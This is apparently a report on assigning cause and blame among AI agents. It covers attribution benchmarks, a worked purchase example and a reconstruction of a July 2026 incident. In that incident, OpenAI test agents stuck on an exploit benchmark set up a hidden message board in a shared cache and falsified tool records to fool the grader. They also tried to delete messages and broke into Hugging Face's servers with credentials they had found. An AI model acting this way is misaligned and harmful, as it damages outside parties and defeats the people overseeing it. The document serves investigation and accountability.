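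Wang and colleagues add a rule for runs that no single correction would fix. They choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In one example, an agent returned incomplete information, the coordinator passed it on, and a third agent made up an answer from it. Wang and colleagues name the third agent, because correcting either earlier step would only have reduced the problem.

In the purchase, the first two definitions never name the same agent. If failure means the loss of 8,100, its earliest but-for causes are A's misreading of the price (a1) and C's change to the limit (c2). Who&When's rule selects whichever comes first, but the two events are concurrent, so the result depends on how the agents' logs were merged.

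For the other rule, suppose nobody can recall an order and D always pays an order within the limit it has read. The loss then becomes inevitable once B has sent its order (b2) and D has read the raised limit (d2). Until then, B could have checked the price, or C could have restored the old limit. The rule selects whichever of b2 and d2 comes later, but these are also concurrent.

Counting the 140 sequences that happens-before allows gives this result:

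| Definition | Step selected | Agent named in the 140 possible logs |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction reverses the failure | a1 or c2 | A in 120, C in 20 |
| Earliest step after which failure is inevitable | b2 or d2 | B in 70, D in 70 |

All four agents can therefore be "responsible" for the same payment, including D, which followed its rule exactly. Which agent is responsible also depends on what counts as success. If the company also needed the item, undoing C's change would not be enough, because D would have refused to pay. A would then be the responsible agent in every log under Who&When's rule.

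The benchmarks avoid this problem because their agents take turns, so the log has only one possible order and "earliest" has a clear meaning. Liao et al. and Chen et al. both assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. Ma et al. exclude logs from agents that run asynchronously.

Two of the test sets come a little closer to concurrency. AgentTrace's invented runs include 50 financial trading runs in which agents analyse data in parallel, but each run is still recorded as a numbered list of steps. *BLADE*'s tests include runs from DyLAN, a system in which agents debate in rounds. The labels for these runs give an agent and a round, so they do not depend on the order within a round. The best step accuracy on these runs was 56.6%.

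None of these tests requires software to combine separate logs from agents that worked at the same time, so the scores apply to conversations whose order is already known. Accuracy would probably be lower with concurrent agents, because the software would also have to work out which events could have influenced which. Even the longest runs in Liao and colleagues' tests have only 130 steps.

A benchmark for concurrent agents could keep Who&When's idea of a decisive error but replace "earliest" with a happens-before condition. It would accept every error whose correction reverses the failure, unless another such error causally precedes it. For the purchase, the answer would be a1 and c2 however the logs were merged, and software that named only A or only C would get half the credit.

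## Reconstructing who did what in the 2026 Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked at the same time, and many of their transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Their message board had no trace identifiers or clocks, because OpenAI never meant it to exist. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what had happened. They could usually establish which agent wrote a message and often which agents acted on it, but seldom what the agents that read it would have done without it.

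### The test that led to the attack

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each on its own virtual computer without general internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

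Many tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and they discovered that they could leave messages in folder names in a package cache that all the agents could access.

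Within hours, the agents could work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a grader would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for information about the grader. On 11 July, this search grew into a mass attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier tests. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check how the agents got the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

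### Matching messages to writers and readers

Agents could create folders in the cache without logging in, so there was no reliable record of who wrote a message. Most agents put a name such as PHASEONE10841 in their messages, but any agent could use any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing messages, but by the end of that day they had signed only 429, compared with about 63,000 ordinary messages on the board. One agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

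Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on about 1,300 transcripts, which contained each agent's reasoning and tool calls. The tool call that created a folder is the send event for that message, and the step in another agent's transcript where it reads the folder's name is the receive event. These events and the order of steps in each transcript give the happens-before relation, as in the purchase example.

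To estimate how many send events they could recover, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the tool call that sent each one. The searching agents found the exact tool call for 93 messages. For six more, they identified the sending agent or its background program but not the action, usually because part of the transcript was missing. They found no author for the last message.

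With a sample of 100, the true rate of exact matches could be between about 86% and 97%. If the rate is 93% and failures are independent, the investigators would find all the send events in a chain of five messages about 70% of the time.

Receive events are harder to recover. Agents read the board by listing its folders, and by the evening of 9 July the main list was 14 megabytes, or very roughly 3.5 million tokens, so an agent would probably have seen only part of it. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the ten most important messages that an agent read in each context window, counting only those the agent did something with. Leaving out idle messages, like C's note in the purchase, makes the graph easier to use, but it means a missing link does not prove that a message never reached an agent. The investigators published no test of how many of the receive events they found.

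Their database contained about 110,000 messages, while the board held about 70,000 messages and files. Many of the extra messages were probably ones that agents had tried and failed to post. A transcript alone can therefore suggest that an agent posted a message when it didn't, so the investigator has to check the transcript against the board.

### Why the earlier transcripts were not enough

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. They sampled 100 messages, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and identified the writers of three of those 15. OpenAI searched more closely and identified six. It then traced 25% of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. Allowing for missed matches, the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

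If that 30% were a random selection, both messages in a chain of two would have a known writer only about 9% of the time. But the selection was probably not random. An agent that asked for something or assigned work could leave fewer signs of intrusion than the agent that carried it out, so the set may have made the last agents in a chain look more important than they were.

For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. It had selected them with a simple search for the part of the cache that held the board, which found agents that used this channel regardless of what they did there. The investigators could measure the improvement because the board and the transcripts were separate records, so any message on the board whose writer did not appear in the transcripts showed a gap in them.

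The fuller set also showed that the investigators had been wrong to think "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a project. It was part of an agent's name, usually that of PHASEONE[big], which had sent other agents hundreds of assignments. (The brackets mark where OpenAI removed part of the name.) In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that led back to PHASEONE[big].

### Estimating when each action happened

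Entries on the board had timestamps, but the transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each agent. To estimate when each step in between happened, Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent learned the real time, for instance by running a command that displays the date. They then spaced the steps evenly between those moments.

Suppose an agent saw the time at 12:00 and again at 12:10, with ten steps in between. This method puts the end of the fifth step at 12:05. If the first step was a command that ran for eight minutes, the fifth really ended at about 12:09.

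The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests:

- the median error was about 12 seconds
- 90% of errors were no more than about a minute
- 99.8% were within five minutes
- the worst was about nine hours.

Errors elsewhere are probably larger, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had another known time close by. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times taken directly from transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

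If two estimated times are each within five minutes of the truth, they give the right order whenever they are more than ten minutes apart. The estimates can therefore establish that 38148c posted Hugging Face credentials before agents first extracted data from the company's servers, since the two events were 19 hours apart. But one agent announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, so estimated times cannot reliably show whether anyone read the plan before the deadline.

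It is also still unclear who did some things first. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool records before the agent whose method later spread, but the investigators note that the times may be wrong. An investigator can often order events without times by using the happens-before relation.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, with times for the main events:

| Event | Time according to Wijk and colleagues (UTC) | Time according to OpenAI (UTC) |
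|---|---|---|
| First message on the main board | 8 July, about 23:00 | 8 July, 16:01 |
| Hugging Face credentials posted | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| First data extracted from Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| First command run on those servers | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The last three rows agree to within minutes. The seven-hour difference in the first row probably comes from different definitions of a message. PHASEONE10841, the founder of the main board, discovered that it could create folders, made several as tests, and then used a folder to ask for help seven hours after the discovery. OpenAI seems to have counted the first test as a message. The two accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI drew on the outside investigation, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publishing theirs.

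### From a request for credentials to their use

On 9 July, the founder came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. Two days later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The published evidence for the steps in between varies in strength:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The founder asks for credentials | its reasoning and its post | recorded |
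| The request reaches another agent, MARB051 | none published | unknown |
| MARB051 gives the search to 38148c | 38148c's reasoning that it must report to "MARB" | inferred |
| 38148c finds credentials and posts them | its reasoning and its post | recorded |
| 38148c uses them to get data from Hugging Face's servers | 38148c's transcript, and OpenAI's statement that agents used the posted credentials | inferred |
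| CURRENT learns of this, repeats it and posts its version | its reasoning and its post | recorded |
| MARB051 sees the news and calls on others to join | its reasoning and its alert | recorded |
| The alert leads JAN183411 to join | none published | unknown |
| JAN183411 runs the first command on the servers | its transcript | recorded |

The weakest part of the chain is between the founder's request and 38148c's search about 26 hours later. Wijk and colleagues believe the founder set off the search, but do not show that MARB051 or 38148c ever read the request. They added the link from MARB051 to 38148c when they were no longer at OpenAI, so they could not check it.

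Even if the request led to the search, it may not have been a but-for cause. OpenAI reports that agents were already asking the board for material from Hugging Face on 8 July, and that other agents had found and used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. If the founder had not asked for anything, another agent might well have asked instead, just as researcher E's message could have replaced A's in the purchase.

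The accounts also differ on what 38148c found. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. Neither identifies the credential used in each later step.

Hugging Face had records of the other end of the chain. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. No shared identifier connected these events to OpenAI's transcripts. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

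According to OpenAI, the companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing their findings. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that its agents had used, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's cache server.

The end of the attack is harder to explain. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and all eleven main coordinators had stopped by early that day. No message on the board explains why they stopped. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but don't know which one or why.

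### Discoveries that agents made separately

Other agents had begun leaving messages elsewhere in the cache about five hours before the founder started its board, but the founder did not know about them. After other agents answered its first message, the founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, when in fact it had drawn them in. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

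An honest agent can easily make this mistake. It can learn about its causal past from its context, but it learns about its effects on others only if some sign of them reaches it. An investigator should therefore give little weight to an agent's own account of who influenced whom.

Agents also invented mailboxes (folders where others could leave them messages) at least twice. One agent created a mailbox on the evening of 9 July and announced it on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, 23619E created its own. It may have got the idea from the announcement, but it reasoned that mailboxes were not an existing convention and that it might introduce them, so Wijk and colleagues believe it had the idea independently. Both agents were reacting to the same problem, a main list that had grown too long.

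In a later case, the evidence suggests copying. An agent looked at another agent's mailbox about seven minutes after that mailbox was created, reasoned that it would use "this new convention", and made its own.

Earlier boards may also have contributed to the July board, even though they no longer existed. Agents had exchanged messages through the cache since May, until OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July and erased the messages. But OpenAI points out that the research model had trained during that period, and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. The model's weights could therefore have retained a habit of looking for other agents. Testing this would require a comparable model trained without the boards.

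### Scoring how far a message changed its reader

Wijk and colleagues wanted to know which messages mattered most. Each time an agent reacted to a message, their software rated the message from 1 to 5 by how much the agent changed what it was doing. They squared the ratings, so a 5 counted for 25 and a 1 for 1, and added them up for each hour and each line of work. A small share of the messages accounted for much of the total.

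This score is useful for choosing which messages to examine, but it is not a counterfactual test. It compares what an agent did before and after reading a message, when the question is what the agent would have done without it. The two can differ in several ways:

- An agent that was about to change course anyway gives a high score to whatever it read just before.
- If two agents post the same news, both posts can score 5, although removing either one would change nothing.
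- A message that stops an agent from giving up can score low, because the agent carries on as before.

OpenAI describes a case that would be hard to score. An agent had doubts about running unauthorised code at Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. If the first agent went ahead, one rater might see a large change, from waiting to acting, while another might see no change because the agent had already been planning to act.

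The agents' stated motives raise the same doubt. The investigators had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when new arrivals peaked. They found an interest in the grader in 97 cases, and a direct assignment from another agent or a division of labour in only 25. Most of these agents shared a reason to attack, and some might have attacked once they had the means, no matter who posted the news. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

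The best evidence of influence comes from an agent that considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto, and 38148c vetoed the idea. In its reasoning, the agent cited the veto as grounds for not sending the email. The veto was probably a but-for cause, although the agent already had doubts and might have dropped the plan without it.

Replay could have settled some of these cases, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it. GPT-5.6 Sol was available but had powered only about 5% of the agents, and replaying one of those would have required a copy of the board as it stood at the time. In Vaid's experiments, many agents that copied a cheat would have cheated anyway, so a score based on transcripts alone could be very misleading.

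### Missing and falsified records

The reconstructed graph has several known gaps, which Wijk and colleagues describe along with estimates of their size:

| Gap | Estimated size | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Messages elsewhere in the cache | at most 5% of agents' messages through the cache | missing links |
| Messages through outside services | a small minority | missing links |
| Activity lost when agents' computers reset | 3% to 4% of activity | messages without a matching action |
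| Falsified tool records | some in about 7% of transcripts | actions that did not happen as recorded |

A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript, but left its messages on the board. One agent later found messages it had written but had no record of writing. As with the restored agent D, an investigator should treat the agent's actions after the reset as a new sequence of events.

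The investigators found 96 transcripts with falsified tool records. Their scan missed the founder's, and they expect it missed others. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader and made no apparent effort to falsify their reasoning, so in the published examples their reasoning reveals the falsification.

Agents also tried to delete messages from the board. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, but they cannot rule out that one did. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the cache to make deletion fairly easy, and the investigators had no transcripts from that final week.

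### Analysis by a model that had taken part

Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. It wrote well over a thousand pages. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one figure, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. One of the attackers had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another Sol agent suggested that the first had perhaps been too severe, because the board had approved the change.

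Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol deliberately misled them, since other copies of Sol had knowingly joined the attack. This is a bigger problem for conclusions about motives than for links between messages, because a person can check a link by comparing the tool call with the text on the board, but may have to read much of a transcript to judge a motive. Sol can also overlook links. In the early check, it found three of the 15 writers, while OpenAI found six. A second search by another company's model would have been a useful test.

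### The terms of access and the responses since

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR had recommended for such investigations before this one. The investigators received only part of it:

| METR's recommendation | What the investigators got |
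|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | nearly complete, on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | none, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

OpenAI also set the dates, agreed to seven questions, limited direct quotations from agents' reasoning to thirty, and could remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment apart from the computing credits, but they acknowledge that in some drafting decisions they took account of the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators. Critics have argued that an investigation on these terms is not independent, because the company under investigation controlled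 its scope and could edit the result.

The limited date range matters most for questions of cause. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The period officially began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The causes of the attack go back further. According to OpenAI, one of its internal teams noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert linked the activity to ExploitGym and a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The public has only OpenAI's account of these decisions.

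OpenAI has since called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation of agents and much more monitoring of their reasoning. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot test this counterfactual claim without the model and the transcripts. OpenAI has also used what it learned from this attack to improve its monitoring, so catching the same attack in hindsight would be weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

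## From cause to responsibility and blame

Even a complete account of what caused the July attack would not settle who should answer for it. The same is true of the purchase. C's change to the limit was a cause of the loss, but C may have had permission to make it. The word "responsible" can refer to any of four things:

- Causal responsibility is the extent to which an outcome depended on what somebody did.
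- Fault is the breach of a duty or a specification.
- Blame also depends on what somebody knew, or should have known, when they acted.
- Liability is a legal obligation to pay or to put things right. It falls on people and companies, because an AI agent has no money and no legal standing of its own.

Cause, fault and liability can each exist without the others. D made the payment that lost the money, but followed its rule exactly and was not at fault. If researcher E sends a wrong price and B ignores it, E is at fault but has caused nothing. In many countries, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution.

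### Degrees of responsibility and blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure causal responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. An event that did not cause the outcome scores 0, and a cause scores 1/(k+1), where k is the fewest other changes needed before changing that event alone would change the outcome. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and scores 1.

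In the version of the purchase where researchers A and E both send B the wrong price, C's change to the limit scores 1, because D would have refused to pay without it. A's message scores 1/2, because the loss depends on it only after one other change, the removal of E's message. E's message also scores 1/2, and C's routine note scores 0. (The measure uses the 2001 definition of actual cause, which counts each researcher's message as a separate cause.)

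The scores measure how close the outcome came to depending on one event. They are not shares of the loss, since they add up to 2. An investigator can use them to find places where a single repair would have prevented the loss. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in engineering, where a component that scores 1 for a system's correct operation has no backup. The old limit of 1,000 was such a component, since nothing else protected the company from a wrong price.

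The score can depend on which imagined situations we accept. Suppose B uses A's price and ignores E's. If we accept a situation in which A sent nothing and B still ignored E, A scores 1. If we reject that situation as unrealistic, because B would certainly have used E's price instead, A scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same two values in an example with two children throwing rocks at a bottle.

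Their degree of blame also takes into account what the agent believed before it acted. To calculate it, we list the situations the agent considered possible, work out its degree of responsibility in each, and average these values, weighted by how likely the agent thought each situation was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman believes his rifle has a 1/10 chance of holding the live bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

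If C estimated a 1% chance that raising the limit would let a wrong price through, its degree of blame for the loss is 0.01. But if C's instructions included a warning that one price in five was wrong, C should have estimated a much higher chance, and by that standard its degree of blame could be about 0.2. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who did not know about a drug's well-documented side effects. His degree of blame is zero if he is judged by what he believed, but high if he is judged by what he should have known. Chockler and Halpern leave the choice of standard to a court.

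Tracing gives some evidence of what an agent knew. The wrong price and B's order are both concurrent with C's change, even when the file is counted, so C could not have learned of them through any recorded channel. The input to C's model shows more exactly what C had read. But neither record contains the probabilities C assigned, and it is doubtful that a language model has stable ones. What an AI agent should have known is therefore usually the easier standard to apply.

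*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left the agent's intentions and alternatives out of this measure, though both matter for moral judgements. In their example, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done.

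### Dividing the loss into shares

To split a loss of 8,100, we need numbers that add up to 1. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, provides them. We correct the agents' actions one at a time and give the whole loss to the agent whose correction prevents it. Because the result depends on the order of the corrections, we average over every possible order:

| Order of correction | Correction that prevents the loss |
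|---|---|
| A, E, C | E |
| E, A, C | A |
| A, C, E | C |
| E, C, A | C |
| C, A, E | C |
| C, E, A | C |

C prevents the loss in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, or 5,400. Each researcher gets 1/6, or 1,350.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, show that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a group's blame that meets three conditions. All the blame must go to members of the group, renaming the agents must not change their shares, and if an agent contributes at least as much to every possible group in one case as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first case.

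The philosopher Cooper, whom Friedenberg and Halpern cite, would reject the first condition. He compares a group's action to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination, so no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. The purchase is a bit like this, since the wrong price and the new limit would each have been harmless without the other. Still, somebody has to bear the 8,100, and the Shapley value at least divides it by a stated rule.

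The Shapley shares depend on whom we include. B could have checked the price, so correcting B alone would also have prevented the loss. If we include B, then B and C get 5/12 each and the researchers get 1/12 each. C's share falls from 67% to 42% even though C did nothing different, while its degree of responsibility is still 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes the general point that the degree of responsibility is meant to compare different cases, whereas Shapley shares compare the participants within one case.

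The degree of responsibility can also be the same for players whose Shapley shares differ. In an example from the same paper, player 3 can change the outcome together with either player 1 or player 2. All three players have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because each belongs to a pair that could have changed the outcome. But player 3 belongs to both pairs, so it gets a larger Shapley share. If no single player and no other pair could have changed the outcome, player 3 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each.

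### Blame over a series of decisions

The purchase is simple enough to treat each agent as making one choice. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies agents that make many decisions, each of which affects the later ones. It compares the expected result of the agents' policies (their rules for choosing actions) with the best result the agents could have achieved together, then divides the difference among the agents.

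They tested several ways of dividing the blame, and each has a drawback. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every possible group of other agents equal weight. In the purchase, it assigns 3/4 of the loss to C and 1/4 to each researcher, which would charge the three agents a total of 10,125 for a loss of 8,100. Another method charges each agent for what it could have saved by changing only its own behaviour. This assigns the whole loss to C and nothing to the researchers, because neither researcher could have prevented it alone.

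The Shapley value always divides the exact amount, but it can penalise an agent for doing better. Suppose B can either ask C to check a price or make a rough check itself, and the company's savings depend on how careful C is:

| | C is careful | C is careless |
|---|---|---|
| B asks C to check | 1,000 | 0 |
| B makes a rough check | 200 | 100 |

C is in fact careless. If B asks C, the company saves nothing. Correcting B first would add 100, and correcting B after C would add nothing, so B's blame is the average, 50. If B makes the rough check, the company saves 100. Correcting B first would now add nothing, but correcting B after C would add 800, so B's blame rises to an average of 400. A deployer that used these figures to decide which agents to keep would reward B for relying on a careless colleague. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids this problem, but it assigns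 less blame in total, so it explains less of the loss.

They also introduce a rule for uncertainty, based on the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this rule, an agent must not get more blame just because the investigator doesn't fully know its policy. In their simulations, the methods that assigned the most blame were typically the most sensitive to errors about policies.

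These results concern expected performance, but an investigator usually has to explain one event. The same group's later paper, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), deals with particular events in a single run, where each agent sees only part of the situation. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual agents when outcomes are partly random, as with language models.

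### Blame for breaking a specification

None of these figures reflects whether C had permission to raise the limit. Gössler and Le Métayer (2013), in *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality*, assume that every component of a system has a specification and that the failure cannot happen if all components comply. They blame a component only if it broke its specification and the failure would not have followed had it complied. They developed the method further in *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*. One purpose of the method is to determine the liability of the companies that supplied the components.

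Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, adapt the method to systems in which timing matters. It has four steps:

1. Find where the suspected component first broke its specification, and discard the rest of its record.
2. Discard the parts of the other components' records that could not have happened if the suspect had complied.
3. Continue the run from there in every way the specifications permit, but keep any breaches by other components that the suspect did not affect.
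4. Blame the suspect if none of these runs contains the failure.

They tested the method on a model of a pacemaker in which two components broke their specifications. One failed to send a signal that was due after 400 milliseconds. The other stimulated the heart's upper chamber 200 milliseconds after the last beat of the lower chamber, when it should have waited at least 850. The early stimulation would have happened even if the first component had sent its signal, so under this method only the second component is to blame. Each analysis took less than 15 seconds.

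The 2013 version discarded everything that came after the breach in Lamport's happens-before order. In a real-time system, the passing of time connects all the components, so this rule would discard far too much. The failure could then disappear from the reconstructed runs even though the suspect did not contribute to it, and the method would wrongly blame the suspect.

An agent that complied never gets any blame. If it broke no rule, there is nothing to replace, and the reconstructed runs include the real one, in which the failure happened. For C, the result therefore depends on the company's rule about the limit:

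| Rule | Did C break it? | What compliance could have led to | Does the method blame C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C may set any limit up to 20,000 | no | the same loss | no |
| C may not change the limit | yes | D refuses to pay | yes |
| C needs a manager's approval, and did not ask | yes | the manager agrees, and D pays | no |

In the first case, C has no fault even though its degree of responsibility is 1. The third case shows that the method clears C if even one permitted course of events would have led to the same loss. A court would more likely ask what the manager would probably have done, which seems a better question for agents whose behaviour is partly random.

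If A and E both misread the price, the method assigns blame to the pair but to neither alone, because the other's message would still have led to the loss. Gössler and Aştefănoaei point out that testing groups is useful when one supplier is responsible for several components.

According to *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015), an early version of the method could miss causes because it did not fully capture how one component's behaviour affects another's. Later versions dealt with this by replacing a larger part of the record. For AI agents, the bigger difficulty is that their instructions are seldom complete enough to rule out a failure. Suppose A correctly copied 9,000 from a faulty price list, and C had permission to raise the limit. The company then lost 8,100 although every agent followed its instructions. Because the rules were inadequate, an investigator has to ask who wrote them.

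### Who can be answerable

Several parties could have prevented the loss in the purchase, and each calls for different evidence:

| Party | What it could have done differently | Evidence an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The instance, such as A | read the price correctly | its trace and the input to its model |
| The model | handle unusual price formats | replays with the same model and with others |
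| The deployer, which put the agents to work | tell B to check prices, or deny C access to the limit | instructions, permissions and earlier warnings |
| The developer, which trained the model | test for such errors and warn customers | test results from before the release |
| The designer of the shared file | require approval for changes to the limit | the file's access rules and version history |

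The first two can be the source of the error, but only the other three can owe compensation. Stopping an instance achieves little if the deployer can immediately start an identical one. A finding about an instance is still useful because it may lead to the party that gave the instance its instructions and permissions.

Counting instances as separate participants can also give odd results. With one researcher, C and the researcher each get a Shapley share of 1/2. With 100 researchers that all send the same wrong price, C's share rises to about 99%, and the researchers together get less than 1%. If one company ran the researchers and another ran C, the first could reduce its share by starting more copies that make the same mistake. If we instead treat all the copies that one company runs as a single participant, each company's share is 1/2 again.

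When many copies of an agent act alike, there is a good case for blaming the design. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he believes his own choice makes almost no difference. Each has almost no blame individually, but the group may have a lot, depending on how hard it would have been for them to coordinate. If no two of them speak the same language, coordination is hard enough that the group has little blame too.

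A deployer can easily coordinate copies of a model that share a prompt, because editing one line can change what they all do. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence in the prompt raised the cheating rate by about 38 percentage points. Friedenberg and Halpern calculate degree of blame by multiplying the reduction in the chance of harm under an alternative action by a factor that shrinks as the cost of that alternative rises. Deleting a sentence has almost no cost, so a deployer who knew of this effect and left the sentence in would have a degree of blame of about 0.38 for each agent's cheating. Blaming the agents separately would not have identified the sentence as a cause.

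Even if the design is at fault, it has many parts, and deployers need to know which one to repair. In the purchase case, the repair might be a better price reader, a lock on the limit or a second check by B, and only the links between events show which of these would have stopped the loss. Showing that the design was at fault also requires tracing. If A and E misread the price separately, their model or tools probably need repair. If E copied A, the better repair may be to stop researchers from seeing each other's answers. I therefore expect traces of individual agents to matter even when the final responsibility rests with a company.

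### Causation and joint liability in law

*Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* notes that establishing liability requires convincing evidence both of a fault and of a causal link between the fault and the damage. The causal link is especially hard to establish when there are several faults. The but-for test cannot establish it when A and E send the same price. An alternative is the NESS test, proposed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, which counts an event as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Halpern (2014) compares this test with his own definition in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. A's message and C's change were together sufficient for the loss, but C's change alone was not, so A's message passes the test, and E's message passes for the same reason.

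If two or more parties are liable for the same harm, the law may make them jointly and severally liable. The injured party can then recover the full amount from any one of them, and whoever pays has to seek contributions from the others. This protects victims when one party has no money or can't be found. Shapley shares could help set the contributions. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to cases where each party's action affected the damage done by the next, and found that the results agreed well with some earlier court decisions. But Friedenberg and Halpern add that courts may also consider how far each party departed from a legal norm, which the shares leave out.

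Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred those who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that such rules assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. One company's agent may hand a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's agent, even though no person chose that combination. A court would then have to decide whether the first company "assembled" a product from parts it never selected. Without a record of each handoff, an injured party may be unable to show which agent caused the harm.

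Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also proposes verifiable identities for agents and explicit rules for dividing liability, such as a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. Her logging rule would connect A's price to D's payment through B. It would miss C's change to the file, so a useful rule would also have to cover reads and writes of shared data.

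### Duties to keep records, and missing records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

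The article probably would not apply to the purchase, because ordinary purchasing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Where it does apply, it requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not specify that they must connect one agent's events to another's, so separate logs with no trace identifiers might comply.

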